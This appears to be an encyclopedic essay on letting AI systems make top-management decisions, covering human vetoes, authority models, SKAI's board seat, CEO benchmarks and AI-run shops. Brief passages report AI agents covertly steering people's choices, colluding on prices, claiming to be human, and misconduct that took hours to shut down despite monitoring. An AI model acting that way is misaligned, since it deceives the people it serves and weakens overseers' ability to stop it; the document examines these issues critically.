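# AI as the Final Decision-Maker in Organisations: Objections, Human Vetoes and Logged Overrides

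## The proposal and how far organisations have gone

Organisations have long used computers to automate routine decisions, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) for managerial tasks such as assessing job applicants. Some researchers have asked whether an AI system could also take over top-management decisions, meaning choices that commit the whole organisation, such as its strategy, a large investment, a closure or a senior appointment. Today a board of directors or a chief executive makes these choices. The proposal is to hand them to an AI system, and in its strongest form nobody in the organisation could stop what the system decides. Critics object that this is wrong, that it would drain people's motivation, or that nobody would accept it. Others look for a compromise in which the system decides but people keep some power to intervene.

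Parry, Cohen and Bhattacharya (2016) wrote *Rise of the Machines* well before the present generation of AI systems existed. They began with fields where machines were already replacing human skill under tight constraints. Their two examples were an army unit that has to devise battlefield tactics and a medical team that has to diagnose and treat a life-threatening condition. Then they imagined similar technology in the leadership of an organisation, first supporting human leaders and possibly replacing them. They declined to argue about whether such a machine is possible in principle, but thought that what had happened in the other fields might very well happen in leadership. After weighing expected benefits against expected harms, they concluded that an organisation could effectively delegate leadership decisions to an AI system, but only once somebody had devised "crucial safeguarding conditions".

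That proviso matters a good deal because the analogy is weaker than it looks. A hospital sees thousands of patients with the same condition and finds out fairly soon which treatments worked, whereas a company that closes a factory does it once and never learns how the factory would have done had it stayed open. Safeguards therefore matter more at the top of a company than on the ward, and an obvious source of them is the role that people keep.

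### Five ways to divide a decision

Suppose a manufacturer has 4,000 employees and six plants. Its AI system has access to the accounts, order book, energy contracts and maintenance records, and concludes from them that the company should close one plant. What happens next depends on which of five arrangements the company has chosen. These range from the most human control to the least.

| Arrangement | Standing of the system's output | If the directors do nothing |
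|---|---|---|
| Advice | An opinion, which the directors weigh with others before making their own decision | The plant stays open |
| Human approval | A proposal that takes effect only when a person accepts it | The plant stays open |
| Human veto | A decision that takes effect unless a person stops it | The plant closes |
| Human veto with logged overrides | As above, but whoever stops the decision records the circumstances and the reason | The plant closes |
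| No veto | A decision that takes effect whatever anyone in the company thinks of it | The plant closes |

When the system only advises, the directors read its analysis alongside the one from their head of production, and they can ask a different question, such as whether to sell the plant. When the system's decision needs human approval, the system sets the question, and the directors decide only whether to close the plant.

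Moving from human approval to a human veto changes what happens when a director is unsure, even though the same directors can reject a plant closure under either system. An unsure director whose approval is needed can ask for another month, and the plant keeps running in the meantime. Under a veto, the closure notices go out on the scheduled day unless someone steps in to stop them, so a director who is unsure and stays quiet has helped to close the plant.

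A person overrides the system by stopping or replacing a decision it has made. The directors might cancel the closure, for example, or put the plant on a single shift instead. If overrides are logged, the directors must also record their reason, such as an offer of a new lease from the local council that was missing from the system's records. The log is kept so that the company can later revise the system to account for information that people had and it lacked.

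Without a veto, the directors learn of the closure in much the same way as the workforce. They still have power over the system, because they could replace it next year or give it different objectives, but that would be too late to keep this plant open.

### Formal and real authority

The table ranks the arrangements by what people have the right to do, which can differ from how much they control in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They give the example of a company, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send them.

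The reason is information. In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, and neither knows at the outset what any of them is worth. Each can put effort into finding out. The subordinate then recommends a project and the superior, who holds formal authority, may overrule him. If she has done her own research she picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she accepts his recommendation. This is perfectly rational on her part, because at least one of the projects is bad enough to make a blind choice worse than doing nothing, while his favourite will probably do her some good too. Aghion and Tirole write her expected payoff as

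E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Here E is the probability that she learns what the projects are worth, e is the same probability for him, B is the profit from her preferred project, and g(E) is what the research costs her. α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree, so she can expect a profit of αB if his preferred project goes ahead. The first part of the formula covers the cases where she is informed and decides for herself. The middle part covers those where only he is informed and she approves his choice, which gives him real authority even though he has no formal authority.

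In the manufacturer's case, the directors take the superior's place and the AI system takes the subordinate's. Suppose, using invented figures, that the directors properly investigate one proposal in ten and the system has a well-founded answer nine times out of ten. Under human approval, the directors will sign the system's choice without a view of their own in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9). If the company abolished their right to refuse, the system's choice would prevail in 90%, so removing the veto changes little for a board this poorly informed. If the directors investigated six proposals in ten, the first figure would fall to 36%, and the right to refuse would matter a great deal.

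Two cautions apply to this argument. First, the model treats E and e as choices, so both would shift if the company changed who decides. Second, rubber-stamping makes sense for the superior only if the subordinate's aims do not conflict too much with hers. A human subordinate may favour perks, career or an easy life, while a machine may have been given an objective that differs from what the owners want. A board that lacks the time to study a closure may also lack the time to notice that difference.

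Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority down to subordinates while formal authority stays where it was. These include a superior with too many matters to give each much time, urgent decisions, and a right to intervene that is split among several superiors who must all agree. They remark that directors who first become involved when they receive the annual report usually have to rubber-stamp it. The same conditions matter when designing a veto. If the manufacturer's directors had ten days to object, many other decisions to make in the same fortnight and a rule that the whole board must concur, they could hardly use their veto.

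Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether a person or a machine should have the final say. An owner has a human manager with his own preferences and an AI system that serves the owner's. E now stands for the probability that the system finds the owner's best option, which takes it no effort, and e for the probability that the manager works out what the options are worth. If the one with the final say has no answer, the other can supply one. The owner can therefore expect e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B with the manager in charge, and E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B with the system in charge.

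If E is at least as large as α, the system should always decide. A manager whose favourite projects bring the owner 60% of the best available profit cannot beat a system that finds the best project seven times in ten, however hard he works. When the manager's interests are closer to the owner's, the answer depends on effort, because a manager without the final say has less reason to study the options. Athey and colleagues find that the owner may then do better to leave the decision with him, and in some cases to install a less capable system than the best one available. Their basic model assumes that when the system finds an answer, it is the one the owner wants. They acknowledge how hard it is to give a machine the correct objective. In a plant closure, much of the dispute is about what that objective should be, since the owners may themselves disagree about what they owe the town.

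Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, distinguish automation, where machines take over a task, from augmentation, where people and machines work on it closely together. They argue that in management, augmentation can turn into automation over time. At JP Morgan Chase, one of their cases, experienced human-resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job candidates' performance and to remove those that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment, which the managers' work had made possible.

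A board probably could not follow the same path. A large bank assesses a steady stream of candidates, so its managers had many cases from which to settle on rules, whereas the manufacturer may close one plant in a decade. According to Raisch and Krakowski, the transition depends on people finding rules robust enough to run without them, and a few dissimilar cases provide little basis for finding such rules. A company could still drop the human check without them, because the check is slow or the owners want the savings.

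### Appointments to boards and executive posts

A few organisations have given AI systems the titles of directors or chief executives. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture-capital firm in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that a program called VITAL, which assessed investments in life-science companies, had joined its board. In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese company best known for online games, named an AI-powered "virtual humanoid" called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Both announcements were widely reported, but they show only that the titles exist. Judging whether a system has authority requires knowing what happened when it and the people around it disagreed, or at least who would have prevailed.

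In the autumn of 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, put an AI system called SKAI on its board. The fund owns much of the country's oil and gas, mining, railway and energy industry. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights, which analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions back to 2008. SKAI's first meeting was on 17 October 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the Prime Minister chaired it and the agenda covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. Fergana News, which covers Central Asia, wondered whether the appointment would help the fund or was a publicity stunt.

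The fund's later documents claim less for SKAI than its announcement did. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a chapter of its report for 2025, lists SKAI as one of eight board members at the end of the year, but the four independent directors it counts are all human. A draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing of the fund's railway company, in the chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". Even that status is disputed. TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* that Kazakhstan's financial regulator had told a shareholders' association that only a natural person may be a director.

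The best account of how SKAI has voted comes from Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, who spoke at a government briefing in January 2026. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports him as saying that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items. For each item, SKAI wrote a conclusion and based its vote on it. Like the other members, it had voted in favour of almost every item.

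That makes somewhere between 18 and 42 votes, and almost none of them are informative. Boards approve most of what reaches them, because management withdraws or repairs weak proposals beforehand. A system that draws on the board's decisions since 2008 might also be expected to vote for the kinds of proposals the board has usually approved. Had SKAI dissented, the seven human members could have outvoted it, and its vote could have changed the result only if they were almost evenly split. The government, as sole shareholder, appoints the members and can end their terms early. Formally, then, SKAI is an adviser with one vote on a board where the human majority decides.

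SKAI's real authority is harder to judge. If busy directors read its conclusions before they vote and have not studied the matter themselves, those conclusions could carry more weight than the vote. Aghion and Tirole describe this situation, but a record of unanimous votes is not enough to tell whether it has happened here. It would help to know how often directors changed position after reading what SKAI had written, which the fund has not disclosed in its public statements.

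The fund has larger ambitions. Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда* quotes the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, as telling the government that within two years 70% of management decisions would involve AI. That can include advice in the sense of the table above, since one of the projects he described gives an oil company recommendations on injecting water to maintain reservoir pressure. In August 2026, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page still listed SKAI alongside the human directors, but the government decides how long the pilot continues. Kemelova (2026) reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that on 1 December the fund got a new head and Kazakhstan's president called for major reform.

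### Delegation inside AI companies

Delegation has probably gone furthest in the companies that build AI, apart from experiments with AI-run shops and simulated chief executives, though these companies seldom give their systems job titles. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what they have disclosed about it. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and wrote the paper to persuade American policymakers to require more disclosure. The paper defines "handoff" as the gradual transfer of research and development to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It divides handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

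Their report includes Anthropic's own measurement that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct the course and approve the output. The 26% therefore describes something close to human approval, applied to research tasks rather than to running the company. Anthropic also states that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured.

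Pistillo and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much decision-making companies have handed over to AI. In their executive summary, they take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. In the body of the report, they more carefully call decision-making the least advanced part of the handoff. They say that people still set the overall direction and that senior staff, such as chief executives and safety committees, still make consequential go/no-go decisions. Given how Anthropic defines "leads", the more careful version is better supported. The summary describes where the authors think things are heading, and there are some early signs of this. In one recent Anthropic project, the agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was the only meaningful thing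 left for a human to do.

Review has moved much further towards automation. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, and people read at most about one in a million. These numbers cover only the company's most-used internal platform. The reading could still be useful if the 50 transcripts are well chosen, but Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the steps by which software summarises the flagged cases and people then review them, so there is little basis for confidence either way.

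This matters for a human veto because people can stop only what they notice, and only if they act in time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which everything went more or less as designed. A monitor flagged an agent's misconduct within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. It then took two and a half hours to shut the run down. A plant closure would leave more time, but once the notices have gone out and customers have begun to look for other suppliers, a veto can't undo all the damage.

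Commercial pressure also encourages companies to delegate decisions to AI. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and as the rest of the work gets faster, each human step takes up a larger share of the total time. A board that meets once a month would be slower still. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating go/no-go decisions soon for this reason, though companies could prevent this by naming the decisions they will never delegate. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions, but it has not yet said which.

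Reserving a decision for people would not by itself ensure that they make it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. They therefore propose that companies slip deliberately flawed proposals in among the genuine ones and report how many of them the responsible people override. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Such a test would roughly estimate what Aghion and Tirole call E, the chance that the person with formal authority knows enough to use it. The manufacturer could test its directors by sending them a closure plan with a serious error in the figures and seeing whether anybody objects.

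## The case for letting the system decide without a veto

A veto looks like cheap insurance. If the manufacturer's AI system makes a sound decision, the directors leave it alone, and if it makes a bad one they step in. Anyone who wants to abolish the veto therefore has to show that it does harm. The argument for that has four steps:

1. Human leaders pursue their own interests, get tired and judge similar cases differently.
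2. An AI system can serve the organisation's stated aims more consistently than they do.
3. A person who can overrule the system brings the human faults back into its decisions.
4. The organisation should therefore remove the veto.

Few people would dispute the first step. In *Why automation, not augmentation is needed in leadership*, a 2018 article for the World Economic Forum, Aurik, a partner at the consultancy Kearney, put much of the blame on how information reaches leaders. He described leaders who work from old data filtered through several layers of management, and who have "faith rather than evidence" that the organisation is doing what they decided. When a project fails, he wrote, it often turns out that everybody knew why except the leadership. Self-interest makes matters worse, because a director who championed the plant ten years ago has a reason to keep it open regardless of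 its accounts.

In *The Now, New, and Next of Digital Leadership* (2023), the leadership researchers Van Quaquebeke and Gerpott dispute the common view that motivating people will remain a job for humans. In a statement on Newswise, they describe many leaders as stressed, overworked, inattentive and unfair without realising it, and predict that AI will probably do a better job than the average leader.

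None of these writers reaches the fourth step. Despite the title of his piece, Aurik wanted companies to automate day-to-day management so that leaders could concentrate on matters that need human judgement. Automating leadership itself, he wrote, "may be neither possible nor desirable". His model company was Klick, a Canadian digital agency with 700 employees and no human-resources department, which was growing by 40% a year. His firm, Kearney, had a partnership with a Klick subsidiary to deploy such technology, so he had a commercial interest in promoting it.

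Van Quaquebeke and Gerpott go further and expect AI to progress from tool to adviser and then to a substitute with complete authority over leadership functions, according to the NeuroLeadership Institute's *NeuroBytes*. Even then, they want people to set the rules that the machines follow. Their claim about the average leader is a forecast, and it mainly concerns how well AI could meet employees' needs for belonging, mastery and autonomy, which is a different skill from choosing which plant to close.

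### How a veto could do harm

A company considering removing the veto is choosing between the system alone and the system with people who can stop it, not between the system and an average leader. The third step is about this choice. The directors decide when to use the veto, and they rely on the same judgement criticised in the first step.

Suppose the system makes 100 decisions, of which 10 are bad. The directors can partly tell good decisions from bad, so they veto half of the bad ones and only a tenth of the good ones. They still block nine good decisions to stop five bad ones. If blocking a good decision does as much harm as allowing a bad one, the company would do better without the veto.

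Often the two mistakes won't do equal harm. In this example the veto is worth having if a bad decision that goes through does more than 1.8 times (9/5) as much harm as a good one that the directors block. A mistaken plant closure could easily pass that threshold, because the company can reconsider a blocked closure next year but can't easily reassemble a workforce. The threshold rises as the system improves, though. If only one decision in 100 were bad, the same directors would block about 20 good decisions for every bad one.

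The third step therefore depends partly on how good the system is and on how well people choose which of its decisions to stop. We discuss field evidence on those choices later.

### Formulas and experts

The best evidence for the second step predates AI agents. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies. The studies compared how well trained professionals and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would succeed. In almost every study, the formulas did at least as well as the professionals.

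In a 2000 meta-analysis, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing formulas with experts, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and they remained more accurate when the experts were experienced. The formulas were substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

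One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same fact the same weight, whereas a psychiatrist may weigh it differently from one day to the next.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody knows that he has just broken his leg, that person should reject the prediction. The council's offer of a new lease, which is missing from the manufacturer's records, is an exception of the same kind. But people may also see exceptions where there are none, so the third step has some force even against directors who know things that the system doesn't.

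A formula needs records of past cases with known outcomes to do well, and people must agree on which outcome to predict. Parole boards can meet both conditions. Deciding whether to close a plant involves some predictions of this sort, such as how often the machines will break down next year, and the directors would be unwise to prefer their own guesses. But that is a reason to take the system's advice on breakdowns, which the directors could do while keeping the final decision.

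It is also unclear how much of this evidence applies to today's AI agents. They run on large language models, whose output can vary even when the input is identical, so they are not necessarily as consistent as the formula.

### Simulated chief executives

An early test of a language model as chief executive took place at Cambridge Judge Business School. From February to July 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had 344 people play a computer game in which each ran a car company. The players were students and managers from a South Asian bank. heise online's *AI as boss* describes the game as a simplified model of the American car industry. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, also played. Players aimed to maximise their company's market value and to avoid dismissal by a virtual board for as long as possible.

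Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* quotes the researchers as writing that the model beat the top human participants on nearly every metric. It passed the best student's market share and profitability three rounds ahead. Cambridge Judge Business School adds that the model faltered during unpredictable disruptions. Entrepreneur quotes an interview in which Mudassir said it "did not do well on survival" because it handled abrupt changes badly.

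The researchers concluded that AI could not replace a human chief executive. Their own start-up had designed the game, and beating students and bankers at it does not show that GPT-4o could beat people who run car companies. The model is also several generations old.

Three tests from 2026 are much longer, use newer models and include a simple fixed rule for comparison. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model a fictional software company with $1 million and 500 simulated days to run it. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with business customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it must infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales records. Research may take weeks to produce benefits, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations. The score is the cash left on the last day.

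*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market for 500 days, each starting with $500,000 in cash, so every agent also had to cope with the others. The score compares each company's cash and stock at the end with its initial value. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had each agent run 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan, in a simulation based on a real operator's sales records.

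| Test | Models | Models that beat the fixed rule | Best model | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | None | $12.6 million (best of three runs) | $15.8 million |
| Yan and colleagues | 8 | 3 | Average gain of $117,000 | Average loss of $47,000 |
| Shi and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 309,000 yuan on average | 211,000 yuan |

The best models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the first test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in the other two. But only three of Chen and colleagues' 16 models ever finished with more than they started with, and four went bankrupt in all three runs. In Yan and colleagues' market, 16 of 216 companies went bankrupt and 145 ended with a loss. Shi and colleagues' five agents all made money, but four made less than the rule.

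These rules are crude. The one that won Chen and colleagues' test keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use. It had an advantage, because the researchers tried many versions in the simulator and kept the best. Yan and colleagues also selected their rule by running it in many simulated markets. A company can't test a plant closure this way. Shi and colleagues' rule combines textbook methods of stock control and uses only information that was also available to the agents, so its success is harder to attribute to that kind of advantage.

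This result only partly supports the defenders. It fits Meehl's finding that simple rules are hard to beat when decisions repeat, but the rules are much more like his formulas than the AI agents are. The agents also did badly on consistency, the benefit claimed in the second step. Consistency matters because a board that handed over its company would get only one run. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, although all three began with the same company and random seed.

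Newer models may be steadier. GPT-6 Astra avoided bankruptcy in all 24 of its outcomes in Yan and colleagues' main experiment and made a profit on average. A defender can fairly say that the best agents now beat a sensible rule in two of these three tests. The tests can't establish whether the agents beat human managers, because they only compare the agents with a rule.

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that AI agents running a simulated vending machine could handle each small task but often deteriorated over a long run. A later version of the simulation, which was built by the start-up Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and even the top models earned only a small fraction of this. Nobody appears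 to have tested the estimate by having people play the full year.

### Shops and cafés with an AI in charge

Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, come closer than anyone above to putting the whole argument into practice. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes Petersson as saying, "Our vision is to automate everything, every part of the organization". He regards failures as useful information about how far away that goal is.

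Their first real business was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of the company's Claude model. The agent controlled the choice of goods, prices and stock, among other things, according to The Decoder. It lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent ran a shop. With newer models and better tools, weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. Making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price helped a lot. Adding a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline did not help much. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it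 refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of it. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots. A company that replaces a human check with a second AI system may run into the same problem.

People still checked every purchase and sometimes had to step in. The agents were about to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. The shopkeeper offered somebody a security job at less than California's minimum wage, but backed off when a colleague objected. When it announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, the project's overseers had to take back control. Only this last case needed an override, because a remark was enough to stop the other two.

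Many of the failures came from people trying to trick the agent. Futurism reports that when Wall Street Journal reporters tested a version in their newsroom, it started with $1,000 and went broke, buying a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A manufacturer's system would face subtler pressure, but the managers of a threatened plant also have a strong interest in influencing its conclusions.

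In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to shops and cafés for the general public. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents under it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. People do the physical work. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

Andon Market opened in San Francisco with $100,000, run by an agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and had answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". It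 had also posted an employee's salary in a public channel. Petersson himself took the experiment as proof that businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

The Stockholm café has fared no better under Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that the café took $5,700 in sales in its first month or so and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers competently, but then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory of past orders and hoped that set-up costs explained much of the loss. By November, the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, adds that on many days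 the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in sales.

Small shops with human managers also lose money, and Andon Labs did not run a comparison café with the same budget and a human manager, so these cases can't prove that a person would have done better. But they do give good reason to doubt that an agent which performs well in a simulation can run a real business unsupervised.

### From running a shop to closing a plant

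Cafés restock far more often than manufacturers close factories. An agent that orders too much bread on Tuesday can order less on Wednesday, but it may not learn from the mistake. Shi and colleagues found that daily growth in assets was lower in a later month of their simulation than in an early one in 13 of 15 runs, though changes in weather and stock could account for some of the decline. One agent repeated four impossible restocking requests five days after the simulator had rejected them. The manufacturer's directors have far fewer chances to learn from closures, and some of the consequences take years to appear.

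Chen and colleagues' test deals with part of this problem, because its agents have to act on late and noisy information, but the researchers still tell them exactly what to aim for. Pursuing that aim in its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol built up a large customer base, wound it down to nothing by day 420 and finished with the second-highest cash balance of any model. Claude Opus 4.8 came third and lost all its customers even earlier. These results were good if the owners wanted cash on day 500, but very bad if they wanted the company to survive after that.

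A stated aim can also leave out limits that a human manager would take for granted. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. They began to coordinate prices, which would put real competitors at risk of legal action. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

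Serving the stated aims more consistently is therefore an advantage only if somebody has stated them well. Stating aims well is often the hardest part of strategy, and the manufacturer's owners may not agree on what they owe the town or how many bad years to tolerate.

Some researchers have begun to test work that is closer to a board's. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) has a model divide resources among departments while four simulated executives, each with different information and priorities, press for different things. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment in which researchers at the business schools Wharton and INSEAD gave human and AI boards the same business case to discuss. Experiments like these can compare how well boards handle information and argue, but it is harder to show which board was right because no company carries out the decision.

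Defenders can reply that human executives have the same problem. They never find out how a plant they closed would have done, so a chief executive may learn very little about closures in thirty years on the job. Aurik's leaders, who rely on faith rather than evidence, are in much the same position. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives, 94% of whom thought that AI could offer better advice than at least one of their board members. But a chief executive with only one weak director could agree with that, and the poll was about advice rather than final decisions.

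The reply is a good answer to anyone who claims that executives have proved their skill at such decisions, but it does not justify the second step. The case against the veto depends on the system's reliability, and nobody has a figure for that on plant closures. If nobody can measure how good these decisions are, nobody can show that the system makes better ones.

Defenders could try to obtain this evidence by pooling records. Companies across an economy close many plants, so a system could learn from far more closures than any executive could. That might bring some top-management decisions closer to the kind of evidence that Meehl had, if companies were willing to share records they now keep private. There would be fewer comparable cases for choosing a chief executive or entering a new market. Even a large set of closure records could not settle how much profit the owners should give up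 to keep several hundred people in work.

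## The moral case for keeping a human decider

Some critics would want a person to decide which plants to close even if the manufacturer had evidence, which it lacks today, that the AI system chooses better than the directors do. They think a company owes the people it binds a process they can understand and take part in. They also argue that closing a plant means choosing which aims count, and that a system built to pursue a given aim can't make that choice. Others add that people are wronged if they lose their jobs because of a decision by something that can't grasp what a job means to them. Better performance would not answer these objections, so defenders of delegation need other replies.

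### Danaher's legitimacy argument

Legitimacy is a decider's moral right to decide for others. People may be wrong about whether a decider has this right, and we discuss their beliefs later.

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) is about public decisions, such as new laws, court judgments and the choice of which taxpayers to audit. Danaher defines "algocracy" as a system of governance in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people in the system can do. Some philosophers judge the legitimacy of such a system only by its results, and others only by its procedure. Danaher thinks both matter. If only results counted, a court could justify cruelty to a witness because it produced accurate evidence. It could also accept a terrible verdict if all that mattered was that everybody had received a respectful hearing.

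He models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good results make a government legitimate, and some group knows best how to achieve them, it seems to follow that this group should rule. Estlund resists that conclusion because the experts may be unable to justify their decisions in terms that everybody else can follow. Danaher makes a similar case about algorithms:

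1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

To illustrate the second step, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they need the algorithm's directions to find anything. He thinks that knowing the purpose isn't enough when the state exercises coercive power. A taxpayer facing an audit should be able to examine and dispute the factors that led to it, although she needn't understand every detail of the software. By the same standard, the manufacturer would have to tell its workforce the system's assumptions about orders and energy prices, not just that the system is good at choosing plants.

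Human boards often fail this standard too. Directors meet in private, and employees seldom learn how they weighed one plant against another. Danaher considers the similar reply that people already depend on experts to explain decisions or even to make them. He answers that this is a compromise we should probably escape if we can, and that data-mining technology may widen the gap between experts and everybody else. His answer is a good reason to demand more openness from any decider, but it gives employees little reason to prefer a secretive board to an equally opaque AI.

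Two scholars at Kozminski University in Warsaw disagree about whether algorithms make decisions harder to challenge. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, argues that an employee who misses a promotion because of a scoring system has to contest a number, which looks like a fact, rather than an argument they could answer. Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, cites work by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell to argue that formal systems can be easier to hold to account because people can examine their logic.

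Both could be right about the plant closure. If the company allowed it, the union could rerun the system's analysis with a lower energy price and see whether the plant would stay open, which it couldn't do with a board meeting. If the system were a language model, the union would need several runs because the output varies. The reasons a model gives may also not be what produced its decision, though this can be true of directors' stated reasons too. But if the company released only a ranking of its six plants, employees would have no analysis or reasons to challenge.

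### From governments to companies

Danaher's argument starts from the state's power to coerce. A company has less power over its employees, because they can resign. A company is also not a democracy, since shareholders usually elect the directors and people who take a job there generally accept that others will run the business.

The freedom to resign protects people from some decisions more than others. An employee who dislikes the company's new strategy can look for work elsewhere and keep her wages until she finds it. If the company closes her plant, she loses the job whether she wants to leave or not. If the plant is the town's main employer, hundreds of her colleagues will be looking for work at the same time, and she may struggle to sell her house and move. Local shopkeepers have no contract with the company to withdraw from. For these people, a closure is not much like a bargain they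 are free to refuse.

The lack of democracy in companies is a bigger problem for the objection. If directors may close a plant without giving the workforce a say, replacing the directors with an AI system takes no say away from the workforce. If they may not, the human board was already acting wrongly. Either way, employees' complaint about having no say is about how companies are run, and an AI system neither creates nor solves that problem.

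Employees do have informal influence, however. A plant manager can call a director she has known for years, and a delegation can ask the chair to visit. A company that hands decisions to an AI system could easily remove this influence without realising it existed. The company could let the system read letters from the workforce, but somebody would have to design that channel and decide how much the letters should count.

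Employees' claim to an explanation applies to companies better than their claim to a vote. A company can keep the final decision and still owe people reasons when it takes away their livelihood, even if it isn't treated as a small state. Danaher lists several obstacles to giving those reasons: trade secrets, machine-learning methods that are hard to interpret, and programs that depend on many other programs. The manufacturer would face all of them, and its customers might also object if it published their orders.

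### Choosing which aims count

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished formal rationality (calculating by rule how to reach a given end) from substantive rationality (judging a decision against values). Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond took up the idea of formal rationality in *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions* (2020), an essay on algorithmic decisions. Its title refers to E. M. Forster's story about people who depend on a machine for everything.

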